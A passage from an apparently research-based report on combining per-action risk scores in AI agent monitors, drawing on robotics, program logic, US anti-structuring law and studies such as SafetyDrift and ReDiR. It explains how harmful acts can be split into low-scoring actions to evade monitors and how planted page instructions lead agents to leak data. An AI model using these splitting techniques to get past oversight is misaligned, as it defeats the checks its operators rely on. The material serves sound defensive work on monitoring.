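An agent's log can also divide the same work into different numbers of calls. One agent might edit 40 files with a single script, while another uses 40 separate calls. If a monitor scores every call at 0.01, the independence rule gives the first agent a score of 1% and the second 33%. The gap can be wider still between the models with the fewest and the most calls per task on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*. If every call scored at least 0.01, the rule would give a run of average length at least 55% for the first model and at least 99.9% for the second, even if neither agent did anything dangerous.

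### Rates, entries and simulated runs

One remedy is to replace the probability per piece with a rate. *A Novel Occupancy Mapping Framework for Risk-Aware Path Planning in Unstructured Environments* (Laconte, Kasmi and colleagues, 2020) starts from maps that divide the ground into cells and give each cell a chance of containing an obstacle. If a robot crosses two cells at 0.1 each, the independence rule gives a 0.19 chance of meeting at least one obstacle. If the map divides the same ground into four cells, still at 0.1 each, the chance becomes 0.34.

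Their map instead stores λ, the expected number of collisions per square metre. For a path that covers an area a at a constant rate,

Pr(at least one collision) = 1 − exp(−λa)

If the rate varies, the integral of λ over the path replaces λa. Dividing the area into parts a and b doesn't change the result, because exp(−λa) × exp(−λb) = exp(−λ(a + b)). *SAFARI* (2026), a method for robots that inspect an area for risks, uses the same kind of map for this reason.

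For an agent, the rate could be per record sent, per recipient or per minute of access to a sensitive system. If the rate is 0.0001 privacy breaches per record sent outside a company, the chance of at least one breach from sending 1,000 records is 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5%, whether the agent sends them in one call or a thousand.

The exponential formula still assumes that separate pieces of exposure are independent. Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023), in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*, describe three situations that need different treatment:

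- Debris falls at random in a mine, so a robot faces a new risk at every moment, even where it has already been.
- A robot boat crosses a minefield, where only the water it newly covers at each step adds risk.
- A pillar stands at a fixed but unknown place in a warehouse. The risk is the chance that it stands anywhere in the area the robot sweeps, so retracing the path adds nothing.

An agent that reads web pages, any of which may contain malicious instructions, is like the boat because its main risk comes from new pages. The shared folder is like the pillar because whether every report leaks depends on one unknown fact. Paiola and colleagues show that the formulas for the boat and the pillar approach the same value as the robot and the obstacle get smaller. So when the total risk is small, which of the two assumptions is right matters less, as long as the estimate counts only new exposure.

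Another remedy is to count only entries into the harmful state. A robot that hits a wall may still be touching it at the next ten waypoints, but it can have only one first collision. First collisions in different time intervals are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up exactly to the chance of any collision. Frey and colleagues approximate this by adding up, over all intervals, the chance that a robot safe at the start of the interval collides before its end.

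In 100 simulated scenes with an average collision probability of 26%, the median error of the plain sum was 948% of the true value. Counting entries into obstacles reduced the median error to 32%. This method can still count a path twice if the robot leaves one obstacle and enters another, so in principle its total can also exceed 1.

A monitor can apply this to agents by first defining the harmful state. If the harmful state is "the customer database is public", the monitor should score each action by its chance of making a private database public. Later queries can increase the harm, but they can't make the database public a second time.

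The most direct approach is to simulate whole runs and count how many cause harm. This accounts for any dependence between actions, and it doesn't matter how the log divides a run into actions. But it can take many runs. With m runs and a harm probability of p, the relative error is roughly 1/√(mp), so measuring a 1% risk to within about a tenth of its value takes around 10,000 runs.

*Importance sampling* reduces this number by making the rare event more common in the simulation and weighting each run to correct for the change. *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (Schmerling and Pavone, 2016) used it on a simulated aeroplane with a 0.4% collision probability and got usable estimates from fewer than 500 runs.

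An evaluator could do something similar with an agent. Suppose malicious instructions appear in one real run in 1,000. The evaluator plants them in half of the test runs, and the agent causes harm in 20% of those and in 0.1% of the others. Weighting the two groups by how common they are in real runs gives 0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.12%. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the test environment matches real use and on the assumed frequency of attacks.

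### A model with five risk levels

A monitor can also estimate hazards from the situation the agent has reached. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tracks the most sensitive data an agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve fixed rules turn this record into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, an agent that has accessed credentials is at the elevated level or higher. An agent that has accessed sensitive data and then does something irreversible over the network reaches the violated level. That level is *absorbing* (a run never leaves it) because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

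Dhodapkar and Pishori collected 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and used 285 of them for training. The training runs contained 2,375 transitions from one step to the next. The estimates below are the shares of transitions from each level to each other level.

| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
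| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model is a *Markov chain*, which means that the next level depends only on the current one. The last column gives the chance of a violation in one step. For two steps from the mild level, the agent can stay at mild and then violate, move to elevated and then violate, or violate immediately:

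0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 + 0.13 ≈ 0.235

Each further step repeats this calculation with the previous results. If P is the table written as a matrix, the chance of a violation within n steps is the entry of Pⁿ in the starting level's row and the violated column. Starting from mild, the rounded figures above give 45.4% for five steps, and Dhodapkar and Pishori report 46.3% from the unrounded ones. Using the first step's hazard of 0.13 for all five steps would give 50%. The chain gives less because some runs move to the elevated level, where the hazard is lower.

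The mild level appears more dangerous than the critical one, which has a 29.5% chance of a violation within five steps, because the table pools very different tasks. Runs at the mild level came disproportionately from research and communication tasks, and all 100 runs of those tasks ended in a violation. When Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate table for each type of task, the chance of a violation within five steps of reaching the mild level was 85.1% in communication tasks. In system administration and debugging, the chance of a violation within five steps was below 5% from any level.

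Their monitor looks up this chance for the current level and type of task, and intervenes if the chance passes a threshold. On 72 test runs, it caught 94.7% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. Showing that model the three most recent actions raised the figures to 57.9% and 47.1%.

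Much of the monitor's advantage may come from knowing the type of task. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and in 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of 157 technical runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run at the start would have caught 97% of the violations in the 357 runs and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe runs. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the five levels help distinguish dangerous runs from safe runs of the same type.

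The definition of a violation is also crude. The rules flag any email an agent sends after accessing sensitive data, regardless of its content. An agent that removed every personal detail before sending a summary could still count as a violator, which may partly explain the 100% rate in communication tasks.

The Markov assumption is also not strictly true. A statistical test rejected it, and a model that used both the current and previous levels predicted the next one correctly 81.6% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the model that used only the current level. In the test of the monitor, however, both models had the same detection and false-alarm rates.

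The chain also implies that every agent will eventually commit a violation if it keeps running, because every level has some route to a violation and no level represents a finished task. The five-step figures likewise assume that the run lasts at least five more steps. Since the table counts steps, an operator who changes how the log divides the work into steps would have to estimate the table again.

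*Pro2Guard* (2025) also learns a Markov chain from past runs and intervenes when the predicted chance of reaching an unsafe state is too high. Its tests covered simulated household robots and self-driving cars.

### Agents that move into riskier states

In SafetyDrift's model, the agent's own actions determine which level it reaches and therefore how dangerous its next action is. *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents* proposes that an agent's actions can bring the system into a risky state, which then makes the agent more likely to act dangerously. The paper describes this effect with a Markov decision process, a Markov chain in which the agent's choices influence the transitions. The effect occurred in an experiment based on traffic monitoring.

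A small example shows how much this could matter over a long run. Suppose an agent normally has a hazard of 0.001 per action. Each action also has a 0.02 chance of moving the agent into a risky state, where the hazard is 0.05 per action and which it never leaves.

| Length of run | Using the starting hazard throughout | True chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| 100 actions | 9.5% | 80% |

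Testing the agent on short runs doesn't solve the problem. An evaluator who measured a 4.6% chance of at least one harm in ten-action runs, and treated a hundred-action run as ten independent short runs, would estimate 38%. This is too low because each short test starts in normal conditions and misses most of the time that a long run spends in the risky state.

Zhao found a related effect of length in four experiments that gave two open-weight reasoning models tasks in which every step could be checked. When Zhao asked for twice as many steps, the models became less accurate on the first steps, even though these were the same in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause most of the effect in one model and about half in the other. The steps were calculations and the failures were ordinary mistakes, so it is still unclear whether agents also become more likely to take harmful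 actions when they expect a longer task.

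## Bounding the risk of a plan before it runs

When a programmer has written an agent's task as fixed steps, choices and loops, an operator can calculate an upper limit on the chance of harm before the agent does anything. The method comes from research on programming languages, where researchers have long worked out what a program might do from its text alone.

### Labels on code

An *effect system* labels each piece of a program with what it may do when it runs, apart from producing its result, and has rules for computing a whole program's label from the labels of its parts. Gordon (2018), in *Polymorphic Iterable Sequential Effect Systems*, gives Java as the best-known example. A label in Java lists certain errors that the code may raise. If one piece of code can fail because a file is missing and another because a connection drops, a program that uses both gets a label listing both errors,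 unless it handles them itself.

A label applies when the code runs. A function that deletes a file does nothing until it is called, so any program that calls it gets the "deletes files" label. Similarly, an agent deletes nothing just by having a delete tool, but any plan that uses the tool gets the tool's label.

Java's labels ignore the order in which errors might occur. Systems that ignore order need only one operation for merging labels, called a *join*, which gives the smallest label that covers both. The join of two lists of errors contains every error on either list. For ordered grades such as low, medium and high, the join is the higher grade, which is the maximum rule.

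An order-blind system always combines labels with the join, so a program that does one thing and then another gets the same label as a program that chooses one of the two. A loop gets the label of a single round, because joining a label with itself changes nothing. The system can therefore determine whether a program can ever send an email, but not how much risk the emails add up to.

### Separate operations for choice and sequence

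Gordon defines a structure called an *effect quantale* for systems where order matters. It has a join, ⊔, for alternatives and a separate operation, ▷, for sequence. It also has an empty label, which leaves any other label unchanged when it comes before or after it.

One of Gordon's examples concerns locks, which a program takes to stop other programs from changing the same data. A program can take a lock, release it and take it again, but taking it twice without releasing it in between is a mistake, so that sequence has no label and the checker rejects the program. A join couldn't distinguish these cases, because it ignores order and repetition.

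The two operations have to fit together:

a ▷ (b ⊔ c) = (a ▷ b) ⊔ (a ▷ c)

A step followed by a choice must get the same label as a choice between two paths that both start with that step. Otherwise a programmer could change a program's label just by rearranging its text.

Probabilities of harm satisfy this law if the join is the maximum and the sequence operation is addition, capped at 1. The empty label is 0, and a + max(b, c) always equals max(a + b, a + c). Addition gives the same result in any order, but it is a different operation from the maximum. Gordon mentions that an effect system could have a sequence operation that doesn't depend on order and yet differs from the join, but knew of none in the literature.

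Gordon also derives an operation for repetition from the other two. It gives a loop that may run any number of rounds the smallest label that covers both no rounds and one round and does not grow when the loop runs again. With capped addition, only 0 and 1 stay the same when added to themselves, so a loop with no risk per round gets 0 and a loop with any risk gets 1. An upper limit of 1 is correct but uninformative, and getting a useful number requires a limit on the number of rounds.

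### The union bound logic

Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *A program logic for union bounds*, developed rules that use such a limit. They designed them for programs that make random choices, and tried them on algorithms that protect private data by adding noise to answers. A statement in their logic looks like this:

⊢β c : Φ ⇒ Ψ

It means that if the *precondition* Φ is true before the program c runs, the chance that the *postcondition* Ψ is false afterwards is at most β. Both are statements about one run, such as "the folder is private", and contain no probabilities.

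**Single steps.** The user of the logic supplies a bound on each random step's chance of failure. *Graded Hoare Logic and its Categorical Semantics* (Gaboardi, Katsumata and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a draw from the standard normal distribution, which has at most a 0.025 chance of being above 2. A step that always achieves its postcondition has a bound of 0.

The sequence rule adds the failure bounds of consecutive parts of a program. Suppose that if Φ holds before the first part, M holds after it except with probability at most β₁, and that if M holds before the second part, Ψ holds after it except with probability at most β₂. Then if Φ holds at the start, Ψ holds at the end except with probability at most β₁ + β₂. For example, a draw from the standard normal distribution is above 2 with probability at most 0.025, so the larger of two independent draws is above 2 with probability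 at most 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.05. The true probability is about 0.045.

**Choices.** Both branches must have the same bound, which then applies to the whole choice. If their bounds differ, the branch with the smaller bound can take the larger one, because raising a bound never makes it false. The two bounds are not added, because the program runs only one branch.

**Loops.** If each round has a bound of β and there are at most k rounds, the loop has a bound of k·β. The user must also show that the loop ends within k rounds, except with probability at most k·β. The stricter version by Gaboardi and colleagues requires the user to know the exact number of rounds before the loop starts.

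If a program has at most a 0.01 probability of leaking data and at most a 0.02 probability of losing money, the probability that it does at least one of them is at most 0.03.

Barthe and colleagues also show how to turn these proofs into proofs about programs with no randomness. They replace each random step with one that always succeeds and adds the original step's bound to a counter. If the counter can never pass β, β is a bound for the original program. The counter follows the additive rule, but the proof covers every path the program could take, whereas a monitor adds up only the actions it sees.

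### Why the conditions matter

The sequence rule works because the first part's postcondition, M, is the second part's precondition. The first part fails to establish M with probability at most β₁, and all those runs count as failures, whatever happens next. In the remaining runs, the second part starts from M and fails with probability at most β₂. The total probability of failure is therefore at most β₁ + β₂, even if the two failures aren't independent.

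The sum of the actions' risks can be too low when test conditions differ from real use. Suppose tests show that an agent's emails leak something with probability at most 0.01, but the testers used only pages without planted instructions. In real use, 5% of the pages the agent reads contain planted instructions. A monitor might score reading a page as 0 because it harms nobody, so reading a page and then sending an email would have a total risk of 0.01. But if the agent obeys half of the planted instructions and leaks data whenever it does, the true chance of a leak is about 0.035.

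The 0.01 bound assumes that the agent has read no planted instructions. Reading a page breaks this assumption with probability 0.05, so that action must be labeled 0.05, and the total is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06. An action that is harmless in itself can therefore need a large label if it may break an assumption behind a later action's bound.

The same problem arises in the earlier example of an agent that can move into a riskier state. Its hazard of 0.001 per action applies only while it is in the normal state, and each action also has a 0.02 chance of moving it out of that state, so the bound for an action should be 0.021. The bound for ten actions is then 0.21, which is valid but much higher than the true chance of 4.6%.

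Conditions can also make a bound tighter. For the 100 reports saved to a folder that may be public, adding the scores gave a bound of 1. The operator can instead treat the folder's setting as a separate first step, with the postcondition "the folder is private" and a bound of 0.01. Saving a report doesn't change the setting, so the condition stays true and each save has a bound of 0. The total is 0.01, which equals the true risk.

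### A worked plan

Suppose an agent reads a customer's file, then either drafts a reply for a person to check or sends an email itself, and finally writes at most 20 updates to a database. The condition that should hold between steps is that nothing harmful has happened and the agent has read no planted instructions. Each bound below limits the chance that this condition fails after an action, assuming it held when the action started.

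| Part of the plan | Bound per action | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | 0.001 | – | 0.001 |
| Draft a reply or send an email | 0.002 or 0.01 | Larger of the two | 0.01 |
| Write at most 20 updates | 0.0005 | 20 × 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Whole plan | | 0.001 + 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.021 |

Calculating the bound for each path separately and taking the larger gives the same answer, as Gordon's law requires. The bound is 0.013 for the path with the draft and 0.021 for the path with the email, so the answer is 0.021.

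Using only the maximum or only addition gives a worse result. The highest score in the plan is 0.01, which leaves out the reading and all the writes. Adding every score gives 0.023, which counts both the draft and the email although the agent will do only one of them. The calculation should therefore take the maximum over alternatives and add the scores of actions that may all happen.

Once the run is over, the log contains only actions the agent took. If the agent wrote a draft and made five updates, the risks of its actions add up to 0.001 + 0.002 + 0.0025 = 0.0055. Applying the maximum rule to this log would treat those actions as alternatives and give a result that is too low, unless the harms were nested.

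An operator who knows how often the agent takes each branch can get a tighter bound than the worst-case one. *Error Credits* (Aguirre, Haselwarter and colleagues, 2024) treats a bound as an amount that a program can use up as it runs. Where the program chooses at random, the amount it needs at the start is the average of the amounts the branches need, weighted by their probabilities. If the agent sends an email 10% of the time, and the bounds are 0.01 for sending it and 0.002 for the other branch, the bound for the choice is 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0028.

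The method also works for loops of random length. If every number of writes from 0 to 20 is equally likely, the average is 10 and the loop adds 0.005 to the bound. The bound for the whole plan is then 0.001 + 0.0028 + 0.005 = 0.0088, less than half the earlier bound of 0.021. But the lower bound depends on the frequencies staying the same. With a new model or different customers, the agent might send emails far more often, and the lower bound might then fail, though 0.021 would still hold.

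### What ETAS and λ_A check

Two systems from 2026 apply ideas of this kind to agents. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming language in which every tool and agent is labelled with the operations it may request. One motivating case is a bug report about Goose, a coding agent. The user had set Goose to ask for approval before using sensitive tools, but a second agent that Goose started used them without asking.

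ETAS has two kinds of label. One is an unordered set of operations. The other describes the possible sequences of requests, using separate operators for choice and sequence. A programmer can use the second kind to require, for example, that a request for approval comes before any request to change files. Before the program runs, the compiler compares the possible sequences with this requirement. It accepts the program if every sequence complies and rejects it if none does. If only some comply, the compiler adds a monitor that checks each request during the run.

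The order of requests is a fairly weak guarantee by itself. One request for approval is enough for any number of later changes. A separate part of the program has to check whether the person said yes, and the system that carries out the changes has to check which ones the person approved.

Tan and colleagues tested the safety checks on part of a coding agent in ten scripted scenarios. Four finished normally and six stopped where they should have. In a further test with six small programs, the compiler accepted the two valid ones and rejected the four with deliberate violations. The scripts supplied the model's replies, so the tests show that the checks work in these cases, but not how much harm they would prevent with a real model.

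Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, describes agents in a small mathematical language, starting from the configuration file that specifies an agent's model, tools and loop. Liu proves that a loop with a limit of n rounds ends within n rounds, provided every call to a model or tool ends. Liu also built a program that checks configuration files for faults and ran it on 835 files from GitHub. It found a loop with no way of stopping in 88 of them.

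Such a tool can easily raise false alarms, because the settings it reports as missing are often in the accompanying Python code. When Liu checked 50 reported errors of various kinds by hand, only 27 were real. Analysing the Python code as well removed 22 of the 23 false alarms.

Neither system tracks a numerical risk. The labels in ETAS are sets and sequences of operations. An operator could in principle give each operation a probability and find the sequence with the largest sum. But the approval requirement above allows unlimited changes after one request, so the bound from that requirement alone would be 1.

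The only comparable number in λ_A is a limit on cost. A loop of at most n rounds costs no more than n times its most expensive call, so 20 rounds at $0.01 cost at most $0.20. This limit has the same form as k·β. The theorem assumes one call per round, but a typical agent calls a model and then a tool, and Liu's test of the limit allows two calls per round. A risk bound could likewise be too low if β covered only one of the actions in a round.

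Liu sketches an effect system as future work. In the sketch, all tools have the same label, so the system wouldn't distinguish reading a file from sending an email.

### Agents that change their plans

Most agents don't follow a fixed plan, because the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. The union bound logic can handle some of this, because it includes calls to outside code that nobody can inspect and an adversary may control. Barthe and colleagues use these calls to analyse a program that answers Q questions, where each question can depend on the earlier answers. They bound the risk of the setup and of each answer by β/(Q + 1), so the total risk is at most β. The proof works because the bound for each answer holds for any question.

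A bound on an agent's tool would likewise have to hold for any use the model might make of it, which can make the bound much higher. The worked plan has at most 22 actions. If the agent could choose freely between reading, drafting, emailing and writing each time, it might send 22 emails, and the bound would be 22 × 0.01 = 0.22, about ten times the bound for the fixed plan. If the software around the model blocked a second email, the worst case would be one email and 21 drafts, with a bound of 0.01 + 21 × 0.002 = 0.052.

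Loops need a limit that the software enforces, because a model given a tool to end its own loop may not use it. If each write carries a risk of 0.0005, the bound on total risk reaches 1 after 2,000 writes. The operator can set a lower limit, but the agent may then have to stop before finishing the task.

The probabilities for single actions have to come from outside the logic. They can be calculated for a normal distribution, but for an agent they have to come from tests or a monitor. They must be upper limits, because adding up best guesses doesn't give a bound on the total risk. If 6,000 independent test writes cause no harm, the operator can be 95% confident that the chance of harm per write is at most about 0.0005, but only for writes made under the same conditions as the tests. If the right limit in real use is 0.002, the loop contributes 0.04 and the bound for the plan rises from 0.021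 to 0.051.

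## Checking whether harm can be split into low-scoring actions

A limit on a run's score is of little use if an agent can stay under it by *splitting*, which means reaching a harmful result through several actions that each score low. Splitting can happen without an attacker, because agents routinely break large jobs into small calls. An operator can test for it before relying on a monitor.

### The splitting test

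Take a harmful act that the monitor scores highly, and cut it into parts that together have the same effect. The run's score must not fall. If s(x) is the score of the act, s(x₁), …, s(xₖ) are the scores of its parts and the rest of the run stays the same, an aggregation rule R passes when

R(s(x₁), …, s(xₖ), rest of run) ≥ R(s(x), rest of run)

The result depends on the scorer as much as on the rule, so the operator has to test them together on several acts, each split into different numbers of parts. Passing isn't enough, because a monitor that gave every run a score of 1 would pass. The independence rule would also pass with a scorer that gives every call 0.01, even though it penalises an agent just for making more calls. Ideally, splitting an act would leave the score about the same.

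The maximum rule fails when a harmful action is split into parts that each score less than the whole, because the run's maximum score drops unless another action already scores as high as the whole. The mean fails too, and adding harmless actions lowers it further. Suppose a run consists of one action that scores 1.0. Splitting it into ten parts that score 0.1 each lowers the mean to 0.1, and adding 90 harmless lookups that score 0 lowers it to 0.01. The lookups don't change the maximum, the sum or the independence score.

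### A transfer cut into ten

Suppose an agent sends $10,000 to a fraudster, either in one transfer or in ten transfers of $1,000. The loss is the same. A monitor could score a transfer of x dollars in at least three ways:

- Linear scoring gives it x/10,000.
- Squared scoring gives it (x/10,000)², because the designer finds large transfers much more worrying.
- Scoring with a floor is linear but ignores any transfer under $2,000.

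Each method scores the single transfer at 1.0, so the undivided run scores 1.0 under every rule. The table shows the scores after the transfer is split.

| Scoring | Each $1,000 transfer | Maximum | Mean | Sum | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Squared | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.096 |
| With a floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The additive rule passes this check only if the parts' scores add up to at least the score of the whole. Linear scoring always meets this condition exactly. With squared scoring, k equal parts total only 1/k of the whole's score, so if one transfer of $10,000 scores 1, a hundred transfers of $100 total 0.01. If the scoring has a floor, below which an action scores zero, the total can drop to zero. Real monitors have such floors. For example, under FinHarness's cutoff of 100,000 yuan, the size of two 75,000-yuan requests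 would add nothing to the score.

The independence rule fails this check even with linear scoring, because it treats the ten scores as separate chances of one harm rather than as shares of a loss. It gives exactly the same result for the single transfer and the ten small ones if a transfer of x scores 1 − exp(−x/10,000). The single transfer then scores 0.63, and the ten small ones score 0.095 each and combine to 0.63. The same formula made a robot's collision risk independent of how the map divides the ground.

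A designer who wants squared scoring can keep it by scoring the running total instead of the single transfer. If g(T) is the score for having sent T dollars in all, each transfer gets the amount by which it raises g:

score of transfer t = g(total after t) − g(total before t)

With squared scoring, the ten transfers score 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.19, for a total of 1.0. The intermediate totals cancel, so the sum is g(10,000) however the agent divides the money. The floor no longer causes a problem either. The first transfer scores 0, the second scores 0.2 because it brings the total to $2,000, and the remaining eight score 0.1 each.

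These increments suit the additive rule alone, because the maximum rule would return only 0.19. An operator who prefers the maximum rule should score each transfer by the total transferred so far, so that the scores rise from 0.01 to 1.0. Adding those scores would give 3.85, because each one counts the earlier transfers again.

### Divided cash transactions in US law

To keep a running total, an operator has to decide which actions to count together and over what period, as bank regulators did for cash transactions. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. The federal regulation *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* (eCFR) treats several transactions as one if the bank knows they are by or for the same person and the total cash in or total cash out exceeds $10,000 in a day. It combines all of a bank's domestic branches and counts night, weekend and holiday deposits as received on the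 next business day. Two $6,000 cash deposits at different branches on the same day must be reported if the bank knows they are by or for the same person.

A total that restarts every day misses transactions split across several days. U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* covers this gap by making it a crime to arrange transactions to avoid a report, punishable by up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, from a manual for US bank examiners, explains that the prohibition applies to any amount, any number of institutions and any number of days.

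The ban depends on the customer's purpose, which a sum can't measure. The manual gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday. The customer could be a shop that takes in that much cash. The manual tells banks not to assume that this is structuring, and to look into the account's history and what they know about the customer.

An agent monitor can copy this arrangement by adding up money sent or records disclosed and applying a fixed limit to the total. It can then treat a series of actions just below a limit as evidence about what the agent is doing, and either weigh that evidence with a likelihood ratio or pass it to a reviewer.

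The $10,000 figure may change. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department may raise the reporting thresholds and consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Two identical deposits could then be treated differently if the bank has known one customer longer than the other.

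### Actions that are harmful only together

Adding can work for the $1,000 transfers because each does a tenth of the harm. Some harms don't divide this way, such as the leaked certificate, where every action scored 0. If an agent reads customer records and then emails them to a supplier, a scorer that rates each action alone might give 0 to both actions but 0.9 to a single command that does both. The additive rule would then fail the splitting test.

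Scoring both actions as slightly suspicious instead doesn't help, whatever numbers the scorer uses. Suppose a private read scores a, an outside email scores b, and a is at least as large as b. Replacing the email in the leak with a second private read doesn't lower any score in the run, so the run's score doesn't fall under the maximum, the mean, the sum or the independence rule. The new run is harmless because it only reads records, but any threshold that stops the leak also stops this run. If b is larger than a, the same is true of a run with two emails and no reads.

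Under the additive rule, the leak falls even further below the limit than this suggests. If ordinary runs contain up to 100 private reads or up to 100 outside emails, both a and b must be below a hundredth of the limit for those runs to stay under it. The leak then scores less than a fiftieth of the limit.

A rule could also look for a particular combination of scores. If reads scored 0.3 and emails 0.4, it could raise an alarm whenever both scores appeared in a run, using them as labels for kinds of action. But a rule that ignores order can't distinguish an agent that reads the records and then sends the email from one that sends the email first, before it has anything to leak.

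A rule that also considers order still fails when a harmless run and a harmful one contain the same actions in the same order. Suppose an agent reads the file *notes.txt* and then emails it to a supplier. The file contains a price list in one run and customer records in another. If the scorer sees only the tool calls, both runs produce the same scores in the same order, so every rule has to treat them alike, as Yu and colleagues proved for live monitors. A scorer that also read the file could tell these runs apart, but it would still need the user's request to determine whether sending customer records to a company was a leak or what the user had asked for.

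So no aggregation rule works in general on *context-free* scores, meaning scores that depend on one action alone.

### Spera's theorem

The same problem appears if an operator checks what agents can do instead of what they have done. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes a system by its capabilities, such as reading customer records or sending outside email. Some capabilities produce others, according to a list of rules. A rule may require several capabilities at once, which Spera calls a *conjunctive* requirement. The *closure* of a set of capabilities is everything the system can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

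The theorem states that two safe sets can be unsafe when combined. The proof needs three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and one rule:

u₁ and u₂ together produce f

An agent with only u₁ can't apply the rule, and neither can an agent with only u₂, so each is safe alone, but together they reach f. This could not happen if every rule needed just one capability, because any forbidden result the combined system reached would trace back to a single starting capability, and the agent that held it would already have been unsafe.

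Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The theorem is useful mainly as a warning about approving tools or agents one at a time. It also applies to a single run in which one action obtains u₁ and a later one obtains u₂.

Spera's remedy is to check the combined set. Spera proves that a group of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities include a *minimal unsafe set*, one that becomes safe if any single member is removed. One can recognise such a set quickly by computing its closure, then the closure with each member left out in turn. This conflicts with Spera's classification of the problem as coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is known.

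Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can become impractical. If a forbidden result needs 20 ingredients and two different tools can supply each one, more than a million minimal combinations of tools can produce it. A live monitor doesn't need the list, because it can recompute the closure whenever the agent gains a capability. A follow-up, Spera's *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), rewrites the model as if-then rules in a database language, so an update can recompute only what a change affects.

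The model assumes that a capability stays available once the agent has it, and that the operator knows all the rules and everything that should be forbidden. The first assumption is cautious, since it ignores permissions that expire. Missing rules are more serious, because dangerous combinations then pass the check as safe. The model also doesn't include amounts or probabilities, so it treats one leaked record and a million as the same result.

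Spera analysed 900 tool-use runs from two benchmarks and found conjunctive dependencies in 42.6% of them. These are ordinary dependencies, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight. The figure suggests that monitors will often encounter steps that depend on several earlier ones, but it doesn't measure how often such combinations are harmful.

### Scoring actions with their history

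The impossibility argument no longer applies if the scorer is given the run so far, as in Yu and colleagues' remedy. The email that contains the records can then score 0.9, and the maximum, additive and independence rules all give the run 0.9, the same score as the undivided act.

Rereading the whole run before every action takes more computing, because the scorer reads one action the first time, two the second time and so on. A run of 100 actions takes 5,050 readings instead of 100. A run of 262 actions, about the average number of model calls in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, takes roughly 34,500. Saving earlier calculations can avoid much of this computing, but the scorer still has to find a relevant detail in a long record, which may include text that an attacker wrote to mislead it.

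A method that needs less computation keeps a short list of facts outside the model, such as which private sources the agent has read, which permissions it has and where it can send data. Before each action, ordinary software checks whether the action would complete a forbidden combination. The computation per action depends on the number of facts and rules, not on the length of the run.

The software can't easily tell which facts apply to a given email, such as whether it contains private data, because a language model can mix everything it has read into a new sentence. If the software treats everything the agent writes after reading a private file as private, much as SafetyDrift's rules did with emails, it produces false alarms. But if it tracks only exact copies of private data, it misses paraphrases.

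The operator can use both methods, relying on the list of facts to decide when to call the scorer that uses more compute. Neither method helps if the record lacks the fact that shows the actions are harmful. For example, the recipient may combine several harmless answers into something dangerous, or the agent may save data in a file that a later run opens. A monitor that gradually discounts old scores can also miss an agent that waits between actions.

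### Reading the whole run before each action

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes ReDiR, a method that makes the agent itself take the run's history into account, instead of scoring each action and aggregating the scores. Before each action, an encoder reads the run so far and compresses it into eight vectors, lists of numbers in the format the agent's model uses internally for words. The model receives these vectors after the ordinary text and then chooses its action. If the history adds up to a harmful task, the vectors should steer the model towards ending the task.

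The encoder is the agent's own model with a small set of trained adjustments. The encoder and the agent can share one copy of the model in memory, so the defence adds only about 1 to 3 megabytes. The model that chooses the actions doesn't change.

The training relies on models recognising a harmful request more easily when it is stated plainly. For each training task, Dai and colleagues prepared one version that spread the request over several turns and another that stated the whole aim at once. They gave the plain version to the model and kept the answers in which it safely ended the task. They then trained the encoder so that the model would give the same answers to the divided version. To protect normal work, they also penalised any departure from the original model's behaviour on harmless tasks.

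The training set had 55 file-system tasks. The tests used three fairly small open models and tasks that an attacker had split over several turns. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded on 295 tasks with kinds of tools not covered in training. MAGE, the strongest competing method, keeps a separate memory of safety-relevant events and judges each action before it happens.

| Model | No defence | MAGE | ReDiR |
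|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% | 25.4% | 6.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% | 33.6% | 6.8% |

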